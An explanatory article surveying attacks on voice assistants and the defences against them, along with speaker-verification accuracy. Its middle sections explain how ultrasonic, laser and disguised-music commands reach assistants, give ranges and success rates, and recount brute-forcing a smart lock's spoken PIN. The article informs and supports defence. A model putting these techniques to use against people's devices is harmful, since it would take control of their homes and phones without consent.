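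*Post-speech recognition request surplus detection and prevention* (Wightman, 2019), another Amazon patent, uses transcripts instead of audio. The servers count how many devices send the same phrase at once and stop answering when the count passes a threshold. This could catch clips whose sound is too distorted to match. But it might also reject real requests, such as when many people ask for the score at the end of a game.

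### What advertisers must do

Amazon still relies on advertisers to warn it. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, a page of instructions for companies that mention Alexa in their advertising, Amazon asks for the final recording at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts, and at least four before most other kinds. It also asks for three seconds of clear sound on either side of "Alexa", at about the same volume. It says an advertisement "will not work reliably" if it opens with "Alexa", which makes sense given how few bits one word provides.

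Amazon recommends leaving the wake word out of advertisements that play on the Echo itself, because it has no reliable way to prevent the device from waking itself. Televisions with built-in microphones have a similar problem. In *The Google Assistant comes up even when I don’t say "Hey Google"*, a support page updated in August 2026, Sony warns that a commercial containing the phrase can activate the television showing it. Sony advises owners to press the back button or, if it keeps happening, to turn off the microphone.

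These measures protect owners only from advertisers who cooperate. An advertiser who wants to trigger the speakers will not send Amazon the recording two weeks early. Even when advertisers cooperate, the measures can fail, as the British cat food order showed.

### Is the speaker talking to the device?

Device-directed speech detection is meant to separate requests to a voice assistant from other speech. It needs no stored copy of the sound, so it can work on a remark that nobody has broadcast before. It should reject a sentence like "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", which the San Diego presenter said to his audience.

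Wording helps a device judge whether speech is meant for it, since "set a timer for ten minutes" is more likely to be a request than "she set a timer and forgot about it". The voice also helps. People tend to speak to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other, and with a higher and more varied pitch, according to research summarised in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an earlier system, developed at Amazon, that combined the sound of the voice with the words and with signals from the speech recogniser. Its equal error rate was 5.2%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts unwanted speech as often as it rejects real requests.

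Apple researchers found that a model for detecting speech directed at a device made far fewer errors when requests began with a wake word. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) trained a model small enough to run on a device by having it imitate a speech recognition model about 16 times its size. Its best overall version had an equal error rate of about 1% for requests that began with "Hey Agent", 4% for those that began with "Agent" and 9% for follow-up requests with no wake word.

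"Turn that on" can sound the same whether it is meant for a smart speaker or a spouse, so no model can tell from the sentence alone. Kim and colleagues at the company Attention Labs therefore built a system that also uses the previous eight seconds of conversation. If someone has just spoken to the device, an ambiguous sentence is more likely to be for the device too. On 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices, the version with a camera scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no missed requests and no speech mistaken for a request. Without the conversation history, the score fell to 0.57. The recordings deliberately included many ambiguous requests, so history would probably matter less in an ordinary home.

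With a television on, the system wrongly accepted 7.8% of speech that was not meant for it, up from 2.1% under normal conditions. Kim and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a speaker in a home picks up about 100 stretches of speech an hour, eight of them meant for it. At the 7.8% rate, it would accept about seven of the other 92, and about seven of the eight real requests if it still caught 93% of them, so about half of the speech it acted on would not be meant for it. A stricter threshold reduced the television figure to 3.4%, but the system then missed more requests.

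### What Google says it does

Google has said much less than Amazon about how it handles broadcasts. In 2019, both Google and Apple declined to explain their approaches when Popular Science asked. Google's recent announcements are about detecting who a remark is meant for. In April 2026 it extended Continued Conversation, which briefly keeps the microphone open after an answer so that people can ask a follow-up question without a wake word. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that Gemini can now "better tell the difference" between a follow-up question and a conversation with someone else in the room. In June, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, Google announced fewer accidental activations and better filtering of background speech.

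Gadget Hacks' *Gemini for Google Home Update* notes that Google's announcement of Continued Conversation gave no accuracy figures. They would be useful because the feature removes the wake word at the point where Apple's model made most of its mistakes. Owners can also make a speaker less sensitive to "Hey Google", but Google says the setting applies to everyone who uses the device.

### An actor, and a child

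An actor can defeat address detection by speaking the way people speak to their devices. SiliconANGLE says the man in the Burger King advertisement spoke to the device "slowly and clearly", as owners do, and he used the wake phrase and asked a normal question. A detector that rejected him would also reject many owners. Fingerprinting can block the advertisement once Amazon or Google has a copy of the recording, but it would not block a new take.

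Combining the two methods would cover more cases, since the address test might reject a casual remark on local television and a fingerprint might catch a national advertisement. But an order shouted through a window would pass both, because the sound reaches only one home and is clearly meant for the device. So would the request of the six-year-old in Dallas who asked Alexa for a dollhouse. Google presents it as an advantage that Continued Conversation works for everyone in the house, including guests. A device would have to identify the speaker before it could treat any of these people differently.

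## Commands carried by ultrasound, light and disguised sound

Researchers have made voice assistants act on commands that people nearby cannot hear, unlike commands from a television. These commands are sent as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for humans to hear, or as laser light, and the microphone turns either one into a spoken command. A related method uses sound that people hear but mistake for noise or music.

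*DolphinAttack*, a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues, made ultrasonic commands widely known and described what an attacker might do with them. A silent command could make a phone dial the attacker, who could then listen to the room. Other commands could send messages in the owner's name, open a malicious website or disconnect the phone by switching on airplane mode.

### How ultrasound becomes speech

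People hear frequencies up to about 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second. Voice-controlled devices filter out anything higher, but only after the sound has passed through the microphone and an amplifier. These parts may create new, lower frequencies that the filter doesn't remove, so an ultrasonic command may still get through.

In an ideal microphone, the electrical output is an exact scaled copy of the sound. A real microphone departs from this slightly, and Zhang and colleagues model the departure with a squared term:

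s_out = A s + B s²

Here s is the incoming sound, s_out is the output, A is the normal amplification and B is the strength of the squared term. The squared term hardly matters for ordinary speech, but it becomes noticeable when the microphone receives strong ultrasound.

To exploit it, an attacker takes a recorded command, m, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone called the carrier. AM radio transmits speech in the same way. If the carrier has frequency f, the sound in the room is:

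s = (1 + m) cos(2πft)

All of this sound is close to f, so nobody hears it. Inside the microphone, the squared term becomes:

B s² = (B/2)(1 + m)² + (B/2)(1 + m)² cos(4πft)

The last part is close to 2f, and the ordinary term A s is close to f, so the filter removes both. Expanding what is left gives:

B/2 + B m + (B/2) m²

The first term is constant and makes no sound. The second, B m, is the spoken command at its normal pitch. The third is a distortion of the voice, and some defences look for it.

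Suppose m is a single 2 kHz tone, like a whistle, on a 30 kHz carrier. The loudspeaker produces three frequencies: 28, 30 and 32 kHz. Squaring creates their sums and differences. The filter removes the sums, which are all above 50 kHz, but passes the differences, which are 2 kHz (from 30 − 28 and 32 − 30) and 4 kHz (from 32 − 28). If the tone varies the carrier by its full strength, the 2 kHz part is four times as strong as the 4 kHz part. The device therefore records a whistle with a faint overtone, although people in the room hear nothing.

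Zhang and colleagues found the expected 2 kHz tone in the output of both types of microphone they tried. Speech is harder to reproduce because it mixes many frequencies, so they also compared recordings of the word "Hey". The recording had a distortion score of 3.1 when the word was played as ordinary sound from a phone's loudspeaker and 7.6 when it was sent by ultrasound. Speech recognition usually works with scores below 8, so the ultrasonic version was usable but fairly poor.

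The squared term also limits range. Doubling the distance roughly halves the strength of the sound at the microphone, which cuts the recovered voice to a quarter.

### Two centimetres to 175

Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 device models. They tested in a laboratory with average background noise of 55 decibels, and counted an attempt as a success only if the device transcribed every word correctly. For most devices they measured two distances, one for the wake word and one for a command to an assistant they had already woken by hand.

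| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for the wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | No success | 2 cm |

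The iPhones all ran Siri, but one accepted commands from 175 cm away and another accepted none. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from their microphones and circuits, and two phones of the same model gave similar results. Some phones also check whether the wake phrase is in the owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues sometimes passed this check with synthetic voices.

The exact-match rule makes some of these distances conservative. An iPhone failed the test if it misheard one digit of "Call 1234567890", whereas a phone may carry out "turn on airplane mode" after recognising little more than "airplane". Other conditions favoured the attack, as the device faced the loudspeaker at the same height and the researchers aimed at whichever microphone responded best. An Apple Watch accepted the airplane-mode command every time with office noise in the background, 80% of the time with café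 noise and 30% with street noise. It still recognised "Hey Siri" in 90% of attempts with street noise, probably because the phrase is shorter.

Song and Mittal, a separate team, reported similar results the same year in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). They switched an Android phone to airplane mode from three metres away in 50 out of 50 attempts. From two metres, they added milk to an Echo owner's shopping list in 40 out of 50. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. When they increased the loudspeaker's power by a factor of about 2.6, the range for the phone grew by a factor of 1.6, from 2.2 to 3.5 metres. This matches the model, since the strength of a sound wave rises with the square root of the power and is inversely proportional to distance.

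### Getting farther away

An attacker cannot keep raising the power, because a loudspeaker's response also has a squared term. At high enough power, an ultrasonic loudspeaker itself produces a copy of the command that people nearby can hear.

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this by splitting the command among 61 small loudspeakers, each carrying a narrow slice of the voice's frequencies. The squared term in each loudspeaker then produced only a low rumble, too faint to hear. The target's microphone received all the slices together and recovered the whole command. The system controlled an Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (about 7.6 metres).

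The researchers imagined an attacker who parks in the street and gives commands to devices in nearby houses. Their attack worked from outside a house with its windows open but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

By 2025, attacks from similar distances no longer required a large array. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) used a solid structure with internal channels that suppress audible leakage and strengthen the ultrasound. Their device runs on batteries and fits in a travel bag. In tests on 12 phones and smart speakers, it had an average range of 8.85 metres and a success rate of about 76%. The same loudspeakers without the structure averaged 2.72 metres.

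Ning and colleagues also tried the device on volunteers walking outdoors. The average range was 6.2 metres when the volunteers walked at a normal pace with the phone in hand, and 4.1 metres when they walked faster with it in a pocket. For a distance to count as within range, only half the attempts had to succeed. To check whether the signal was inaudible, the researchers asked 42 people aged 8 to 30 to listen for it in a very quiet room. A few heard something faint from half a metre or less. Like the 2018 system, this one works poorly through walls, windows and curtains.

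Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attached a transmitter to the underside of a table and sent commands through it to a phone on top. Objects on the table, which block ultrasound in the air, made little difference. The main difficulty is that different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, so the command arrives spread out in time. They adjusted the signal in advance to compensate. On six phones, the median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and 82.8% for making it carry out a command. An earlier method without the adjustment woke the assistants at a median rate of no more than 74%. Half the commands worked at a range of 1.1 to 1.6 metres, depending on the table's material, so this attack suits a café or meeting room that the attacker can prepare.

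### Commands by laser

In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues found that microphones respond to light as well as sound. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening above a device's microphone. The microphone produced the same electrical signal as if someone had spoken the command.

To find out why microphones respond to light, researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. The strongest response came from the chip that processes the signal, where light generates a small current. Covering the chip with opaque resin eliminated that response. Light on the thin membrane that normally vibrates with sound still produced a signal, and the researchers suspect that light makes the membrane move slightly.

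The team tested 17 devices with four commands, including "open the garage door". They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. Using a laser no more powerful than a legal laser pointer, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres. That was the full length of the corridor, so the maximum range may be greater. Even with a stronger laser, the range for phones was only 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Samsung Galaxy S9 and a Google Pixel 2.

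Light can carry commands through closed windows, which stopped the ultrasonic attack of 2018. Sugawara and colleagues used light to send a command from a bell tower to a Google Home 75 metres away, on a fourth-floor window sill behind a closed double-glazed window. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim. The attack can also fail abruptly as distance increases. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

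Some smart locks ask for a spoken PIN before they open, which should stop an attacker who can only send commands. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app. Google Assistant left the PIN check to the lock's maker, and one popular lock had no limit on attempts. A program that spoke one code after another eventually opened it, and trying every four-digit code would have taken at most 36 hours. One garage-door controller asked for no PIN.

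### Ordinary loudspeakers

All these attacks require someone to bring special equipment near the device. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removed that requirement by using loudspeakers the victim already owns. A video, website or app plays the hidden command through a phone or computer, and the command can reach a microphone on the same device or on another one nearby, such as an Echo on the desk. The paper gives a maximum distance of 4.6 metres between loudspeaker and microphone.

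Ordinary loudspeakers cannot produce much above 22 kHz, so the signal has to fit between about 16 and 22 kHz, a range where Xia and colleagues consider human hearing insensitive. But a child might notice a signal that a parent does not. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can still hear them.

Many assistants mute or turn down their own loudspeaker as soon as they detect the wake word, so that they can hear the request. A device that attacks itself has to play the command in the short delay before this happens. The owner may also hear the assistant's answer. Xia and colleagues could silence Siri's answers without silencing the attack, because Siri's voice has a separate volume control. On Alexa and Google Assistant, one control sets the volume of both the answers and the attack.

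A hidden command in a popular video would resemble the broadcasts that set off Echoes in 2017, except that nobody would hear it. Amazon compares requests from many homes and might still detect the command if enough people watched at the same time.

### Commands disguised as noise or music

Ultrasound and lasers exploit the microphone, whereas disguised commands exploit the speech recognition software. The software reduces sound to a set of measurements, which leave out some of the detail that people hear, and then finds the most probable words. Two recordings that sound completely different to a person can therefore produce the same transcript.

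Researchers first used this gap to make commands that sounded like garbled noise. According to Song and Mittal, researchers in a 2015 study used no knowledge of how the recogniser worked, and altered ordinary commands until people could not understand them but assistants still could. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues improved the method under more realistic conditions. They also developed a stronger version for an attacker who knows the recogniser's internal workings and can calculate which changes to the sound will produce the desired words. However, people could still hear the noise and might become suspicious.

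Music is a better disguise for a command. CommanderSong, a method from 2018, makes small changes to a song until the recogniser transcribes a command. A listener hears the song with some distortion. Because the result is an ordinary recording, it can spread online.

Such attacks have a short range, and their success varies. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) gives figures for five methods published between 2018 and 2024. Devil's Whisper had the highest success rate, 90% at two metres, and CommanderSong succeeded 82% of the time at 1.5 metres. The three newer methods succeeded in 65 to 86% of attempts, but at half a metre or less.

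A method called VRIFLE combines disguise with ultrasound. While the owner is speaking to the device, VRIFLE adds an inaudible signal that changes what the recogniser transcribes. Ning and colleagues report a range of 1.8 metres. The method could be a problem for a device that checks who is speaking, because the owner really is speaking and only the transcribed words are wrong.

### What still works on newer devices

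The best recent evidence is for ultrasound sent through the air. The 2025 travel-bag device worked on a fifth-generation Echo Dot and on phones up to the iPhone 14 Pro, where it succeeded 90% of the time at 9.2 metres. The attack through a tabletop worked on a Samsung Galaxy S24, released in 2024. The weakness that DolphinAttack exposed therefore remained in newer models eight years later.

The evidence for the other methods is older or less direct. The laser results come from devices on sale by 2019, when Sugawara and colleagues told the manufacturers about the problem and then made it public. *MetaGuardian* includes newer phones, such as the iPhone 16 Pro and Pixel 8 Pro, but it tested a protective cover, and its success rates for unprotected devices seem to come from the original studies. It therefore provides little evidence on whether near-ultrasound or disguised music would still control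 those phones without the cover. Its laser test did not send commands to a phone.

Disguised commands may also stop working sooner than ultrasonic ones. A company can quickly replace its speech recognition software, and a song tuned to the old version may fail on the new one. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphones, which the company cannot replace in devices it has already sold.

The evidence for all these methods comes from researchers' experiments on their own devices and on phones carried by volunteers. It shows that the commands work, but includes no confirmed case of anyone using them against a real victim. Such a case would be hard to recognise. The device might light up or answer, and an Echo's commands appear in the account's log, which Sugawara and colleagues used to check their results. But an owner who found a strange request there would have no reason to suspect ultrasound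 or a laser.

### Blocking the signal at the microphone

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their commands well. Xia and colleagues later found that the phone also resisted near-ultrasound, and traced this to an amplifier with low gain, which keeps the squared term small. They advise against copying this design, because they think a weaker amplifier also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. A second microphone that picks up only ultrasound would avoid that problem, but it would add a part to every device. Roy and colleagues expected such a microphone to be enough to detect the attack.

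Sugawara and colleagues suggest blocking lasers with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around, but they did not test one. Some microphone makers already cover the chip with resin, although the experiment with the opened microphone suggests that this would be only a partial solution.

*MetaGuardian* is a plastic cover that fits over an existing device's microphone. Small cavities inside it absorb ultrasound. Another passage strongly amplifies sounds between 2 and 4 kHz, which distorts the fine detail that a disguised command depends on but leaves ordinary speech recognisable. Ning and colleagues tested the cover on nine devices. At the distances where attacks had succeeded in earlier studies, it stopped every ultrasonic and disguised command. From half a metre, it still stopped more than 93% of the ultrasonic ones. The devices still understood every normal command from 20 volunteers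 and a synthetic voice. In a test with a light sensor, the cover also blocked all the light from a laser.

These are good results from a controlled laboratory, but owners would have to fit the cover themselves. The version for phones is about 4 cm wide, and a smart speaker needs one for each microphone. Most people would probably not accept this to prevent an attack they have never heard of.

### Looking for traces of the squared term

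Software can instead examine the recording for signs that the voice arrived as ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly sorted the remaining 14 into genuine and ultrasonic. This sample is too small to show how the classifier would perform in a home.

Roy and colleagues based their detector on the distortion term, (B/2) m². A voice contains a series of related frequencies, and squaring it produces new frequencies equal to the differences between them. Some of these fall below about 50 hertz, where human speech has almost no energy. The detector looks there for a faint pattern that follows the voice. An attacker can try to cancel or bury the pattern, but Roy and colleagues argue that this either damages the command or adds suspicious energy in the same low range.

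In tests, the detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. If half the test recordings were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the genuine commands. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would lose about four a week, though it would probably never face an attack.

Ning and colleagues later found a more serious weakness when they repeated the test on nine phones in a quiet laboratory. The detector succeeded more than 90% of the time on five of them, including the iPhone 12 and 13, but less than 63.3% of the time on the other four, including the iPhone 14 Pro and two Pixels. They explain the gap by differences between microphones, which change the traces the software looks for. Two of these researchers also developed the *MetaGuardian* cover, so they had an interest in showing that software falls short, but the gap between phones is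 large. A manufacturer could perhaps reduce it by tuning the detector to each model.

Xia and colleagues argue that a carefully designed signal, such as their own, can evade detectors of this kind. Their alternative detector looks for the near-ultrasound itself, which they reason a microphone must pick up for the attack to work. The commercial devices they had did not let them install it, so they tested it only in a simulation, where it made no errors.

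### Comparing microphones, and jamming

Smart speakers usually have several microphones. A voice in the room reaches all of them, but a narrow laser beam hits only one. Sugawara and colleagues successfully attacked each device through a single microphone, so the devices evidently did not check that the microphones' signals matched. A software change could add this check, which should stop a simple laser attack, though a wide beam that covers all the microphones might defeat it.

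The same idea can help against ultrasound. EarArray, a method from 2021, compares when a sound reaches different microphones to tell an ultrasonic command from a voice. Xia and colleagues accept that such methods can defeat inaudible commands, including their own, but object that many devices lack the necessary sensors. That objection seems weaker for smart speakers and recent phones, since every device in the laser study had more than one microphone.

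Most detectors can only reject a command or switch off the assistant. Liu and colleagues tried to spoil the command while leaving the assistant available to its owner. In their system, the phone continuously plays an ultrasonic jamming signal. If an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's squared term mixes the two into speech that the recogniser cannot understand. When only the owner is speaking, the jamming signal has no attacking carrier to mix with, so it has little effect on the recording.

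The jamming stopped more than 98% of ultrasonic commands from half a metre, whether they came through the air or the table, and the phones still responded to normal speech. It would not stop a laser aimed at the microphone or a command hidden in a song, because neither depends on an ultrasonic carrier. Against those attacks, Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the device ask a simple random question before it acts. An attacker outside a closed window may not hear the question, and a command recorded in advance cannot include the answer.

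## How a device recognises a person's voice

In 2018 Apple explained how an iPhone compares each new "Hey Siri" with its owner's voice profile. That account is still a good guide because newer systems follow much the same steps with better neural networks.

### From five phrases to a score

During enrolment, the owner says "Hey Siri" three times, then "Hey Siri, how is the weather today?" and "Hey Siri, it's me." The phone turns each "Hey Siri" into a speaker vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The lists are all the same length, however quickly the owner speaks, so the phone can compare any two.

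The wake-word detector divides the phrase into short successive pieces of sound. The phone ignores the pieces that are mostly silence and takes 26 measurements of each of the other 17, which gives 442 numbers. These depend on the room and the speaker's mood as well as the voice. A neural network then reduces them to 100 numbers that depend mainly on who is speaking.

Apple trained a neural network to identify the speaker of each recording from among 16,000 users, with about 150 recordings of each. It then removed the final layer, which identified the speaker, and used the output of the layer before it as the speaker vector. These vectors are similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people, even people who were not among the 16,000.

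When the phone next detects "Hey Siri", it computes a vector for the new phrase and compares it with each stored vector using the cosine score:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, n is how many numbers each contains, and |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

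Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 100. The owner's stored vector is (3, 4) and a new phrase gives (4, 3). The products of the matching numbers add up to 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A visitor whose phrase gives (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60.

The phone averages the new phrase's scores against all the stored vectors and wakes if the average is above a threshold. If the owner's new phrase scores 0.81, 0.76, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.74 against the five enrolment phrases, the average is 0.76, so a phone with a threshold of 0.65 would wake.

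### How one wrong voice can corrupt a profile

People tend to enrol in a quiet room and then use the phone in a car or a noisy kitchen. To cover these conditions, the phone adds the vector of each phrase it accepts to the profile, until the profile holds 40 vectors. An owner who says "Hey Siri" 20 times a day would fill the 35 free places in about two days. The profile then stops growing, so it may well contain no example of the owner speaking with a cold.

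The phone also stores a vector when it accepts the wrong person. Suppose the threshold is 0.54, two phrases from the same person score 0.8 against each other, and a phrase from the owner scores 0.5 against one from the owner's brother. The phone normally rejects the brother, but if he sounds more like the owner one morning and scores above 0.54, the phone accepts him and stores a vector of his voice.

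| Vectors in the profile | Owner's average score | Brother's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the owner | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 5 from the owner, 1 from the brother | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| 5 from the owner, 3 from the brother | 0.688 | 0.613 |
| 5 from the owner, 35 from the brother | 0.538 | 0.763 |

After the phone mistakenly accepts the brother once, his ordinary voice passes the threshold, and each further acceptance raises his score. The last row shows an extreme case in which his vectors fill every free place in the profile and the phone rejects its owner. In practice, the owner's phrases would take many of those places and slow the process down. A later mistake would also have less effect. If the profile already held 39 of the owner's vectors, adding one from the brother would raise his score only to 0.508, and the phone would keep rejecting him.

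Apple warned about this danger and used the five enrolment phrases to make early mistakes less likely. It also hoped eventually to drop enrolment and let each profile start empty, which would make the first few phrases even riskier. Replacing the neural network would not repair a corrupted profile, because the phone keeps the recordings its vectors were made from so that it can rebuild the profile after an update. Those recordings would include the brother's.

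### Apple's error rates in a shared home

Apple compared three ways of producing the speaker vector. Using recordings of 200 users, it measured each one's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the rates of imposter accepts and false rejects are the same. It then tested the complete feature, including the wake-word detector, with 150 users and 2,800 hours of podcasts and other sound that did not contain the wake phrase.

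| Method | Equal error rate | False accepts | False rejects | Imposter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without a neural network | 8.0% | 2 a month | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Small neural network | 5.3% | 1 a month | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Larger neural network | 4.3% | 1 a month | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The false-accept figures are rough. If a month means a month of continuous sound, 2,800 hours is less than four months, so "1 a month" represents about four false accepts.

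Suppose everyone in a home, including the phone's owner, says "Hey Siri" 20 times a day within range of the phone. With the larger network, the phone would fail to respond to its owner about once a day. Each of the other residents would wake it 0.64 times a day, so three of them would wake it about 13 times a week. That is tolerable for a feature meant to reduce annoyance, but too often for one that unlocks a front door.

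At the same rates, about one of the 35 vectors added to a new profile while it fills up would come from the other person in a two-person home.

These are averages, and the error rate probably varies between pairs of residents. If a phone accepted the other person half the time in one pair out of 20, and 0.75% of the time in the remaining pairs, the average would still be 3.2%. Most owners would have about one unwanted activation a week from the other person, but one in 20 would have ten a day.

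### Why relatives are harder to tell apart

Two people whose voices a device confuses are likely to be related. Relatives often have similar vocal tracts, and people who live together tend to share an accent and habits of speech. Apple's 200 test users were chosen at random, and their average pitches were spread evenly from 75 to 250 hertz, whereas two brothers would usually be much closer in pitch.

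In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) measured how kinship affects voice recognition, using YouTube recordings of public figures and their relatives. The best of their three models, ReDimNet, had an equal error rate of 5.26% when the other speaker was unrelated and 9.83% when the two were family. Two sisters or two brothers were easier to confuse than a brother and a sister. Only 3.4% of the comparisons between different people involved relatives, so the overall rate of 5.41% barely reflects the problem. The rate for relatives is more relevant to a family home, where most of the other voices belong to relatives.

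If Apple's imposter accepts rose in the same proportion, each relative would wake the phone about eight times a week. The real increase could be larger, because an equal error rate is measured at the threshold that makes the two error rates equal for the group being tested. A phone with a threshold suited to strangers would accept relatives too often.

Identical twins are the hardest case. In *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024) recorded ten pairs of Brazilian twin brothers in quiet rooms. The equal error rate between twins was 20% with five seconds of speech and 10% with 30 seconds, but no more than about 1% between unrelated men. With five-second samples, the most similar twins had an average cosine score (a measure of similarity) of 0.69, while one man's own recordings averaged only 0.59 against each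 other. Any threshold low enough to accept that man reliably would usually accept one of those twins as the other. The least similar twins averaged only 0.31, so a system would rarely confuse some pairs.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call a speaker vector a speaker embedding. Their standard test is VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities on YouTube. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that, on the original VoxCeleb1 test list, an older statistical method has an equal error rate of 8.8% and ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network, has a rate of 0.8%.

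By September 2026 the rate had fallen further. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, trained a fairly small network on almost 64,000 speakers. With four seconds of speech from each clip, its error rate was 0.35% on the same list and 1.06% on a harder one. When they damaged the recordings in 26 ways, for example with noise, echoes and phone-line compression, the error rate rose to 2.0%, compared with 7.2% for the network they had started from. They caution that the damage was artificial and that a score below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a system works well elsewhere.

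These figures are for research models, and the phones and speakers on sale may do better or worse. They also can't be compared directly with Apple's 4.3%, because Apple's system had only the two words "Hey Siri" to work with. *FineSpeaker* (2026) measured how much the length of the speech affects recognition. The table gives its results for one version of ReDimNet on VoxCeleb1 and on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese recordings from many kinds of programme.

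| Speech available | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb1 | Equal error rate, CN-Celeb |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| 1 second | 4.2% | 17.6% |
| Half a second | 11.3% | 23.1% |

"Alexa" on its own lasts well under a second. *FineSpeaker*'s own model reduced the half-second error rates to 9.1% and 21.0%, so the problem remains. Longer enrolment does not solve it either. In *DAME* (2026), a system that compared five seconds of enrolment speech with a one-second phrase had an error rate of 4.3%, against 1.0% for full recordings. A training method designed for short speech cut the 4.3% to 3.3%. With a wake word, unlike in these tests, the device always compares the same words, which should make it easier to separate the voice from what the person said.

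The difference between the two columns also suggests that error rates depend on training data. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) tested one ECAPA model that had an error rate of 0.91% on VoxCeleb1 and 18.28% on CN-Celeb. In *FineSpeaker*, the same type of network had an error rate of 8.8% on CN-Celeb after training on data that included Chinese recordings.

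### Children, ageing, illness and accents

Children have the clearest disadvantage. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) took an ECAPA network trained on adult voices and tested it on scripted speech from American schoolchildren. Its equal error rate was 30.65% in kindergarten, 12.55% in grade 5 and 6.15% in grade 10, compared with 0.8% for adults. Random guessing would give 50%. The six-year-old in Dallas who asked for a dollhouse would have been in one of the groups with the highest error rates.

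Further training on children's speech cut the error rate for kindergarten children to 8.9%, but raised the rate for adults to 7.01%. Zheng and colleagues then combined the two networks, using a third to estimate whether the speaker was a child or an adult and give more weight to the matching network. The combined system kept the 8.9% rate for kindergarten children and had a rate of 1.89% for adults. A family device could use a similar system, although its error rate would still be several times as high for the youngest children as for adults.

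Children's voices also change quickly, so a profile made at six may not match the child's voice at eight. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested new training methods on recordings of the same children one, two and three years apart. The methods reduced the average error rate by 19.4% for recordings one year apart but by only 6.1% for those three years apart. Parents can update the profile by recording the child again, and Google's app has a retraining option.

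Adults' voices change more slowly. In *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected weekly recordings of 293 people, some over as long as 17 years, and report that ageing makes recognition less accurate. Differences between young and old speakers are a poor guide to how one voice ages, so it matters to follow the same people. *VoxKnesset* (2026) took a model that had learned to estimate age from many speakers and tested it on later recordings of the same person. The model estimated that one or two years had passed, whatever the true interval.

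A voice can also change within minutes. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) averaged the equal error rates of 12 models on acted emotional speech. The average was 8.3% when the enrolment and the later speech were both neutral, and 25.6% when the enrolment was neutral and the later speech fearful. When both were fearful it was 19.1%, so it seems to be hard to recognise a speaker from fearful speech even without a mismatch, and the mismatch makes it harder. Five of the models had no special training in telling speakers apart, so all three figures are higher than they would be for a good product. Even so, a device may be least likely to recognise its owner in an emergency.

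A cold or a sore throat might cause a similar mismatch, but tests of fearful speech can't show whether it does. That would require recordings of the same people when ill and when well.

The evidence on accents is weaker than the evidence on children. In *Graph-based Multi-View Fusion and Local Adaptation*, a study from Amazon, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2022) warn that training on a large general population favours the majority and can give worse results for people with regional or non-native accents. Kamel and colleagues included non-native speakers of English, but their comparison group came from a different collection of recordings, so their results can't separate the effect of an accent from differences in how the speech was recorded.

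### From the benchmark to the living room

A celebrity in an interview usually talks at length and close to a microphone. Someone in a kitchen may say "stop" from across the room while a relative is talking and the television is on. Each of these differences makes the speaker harder to recognise, and they often occur together.

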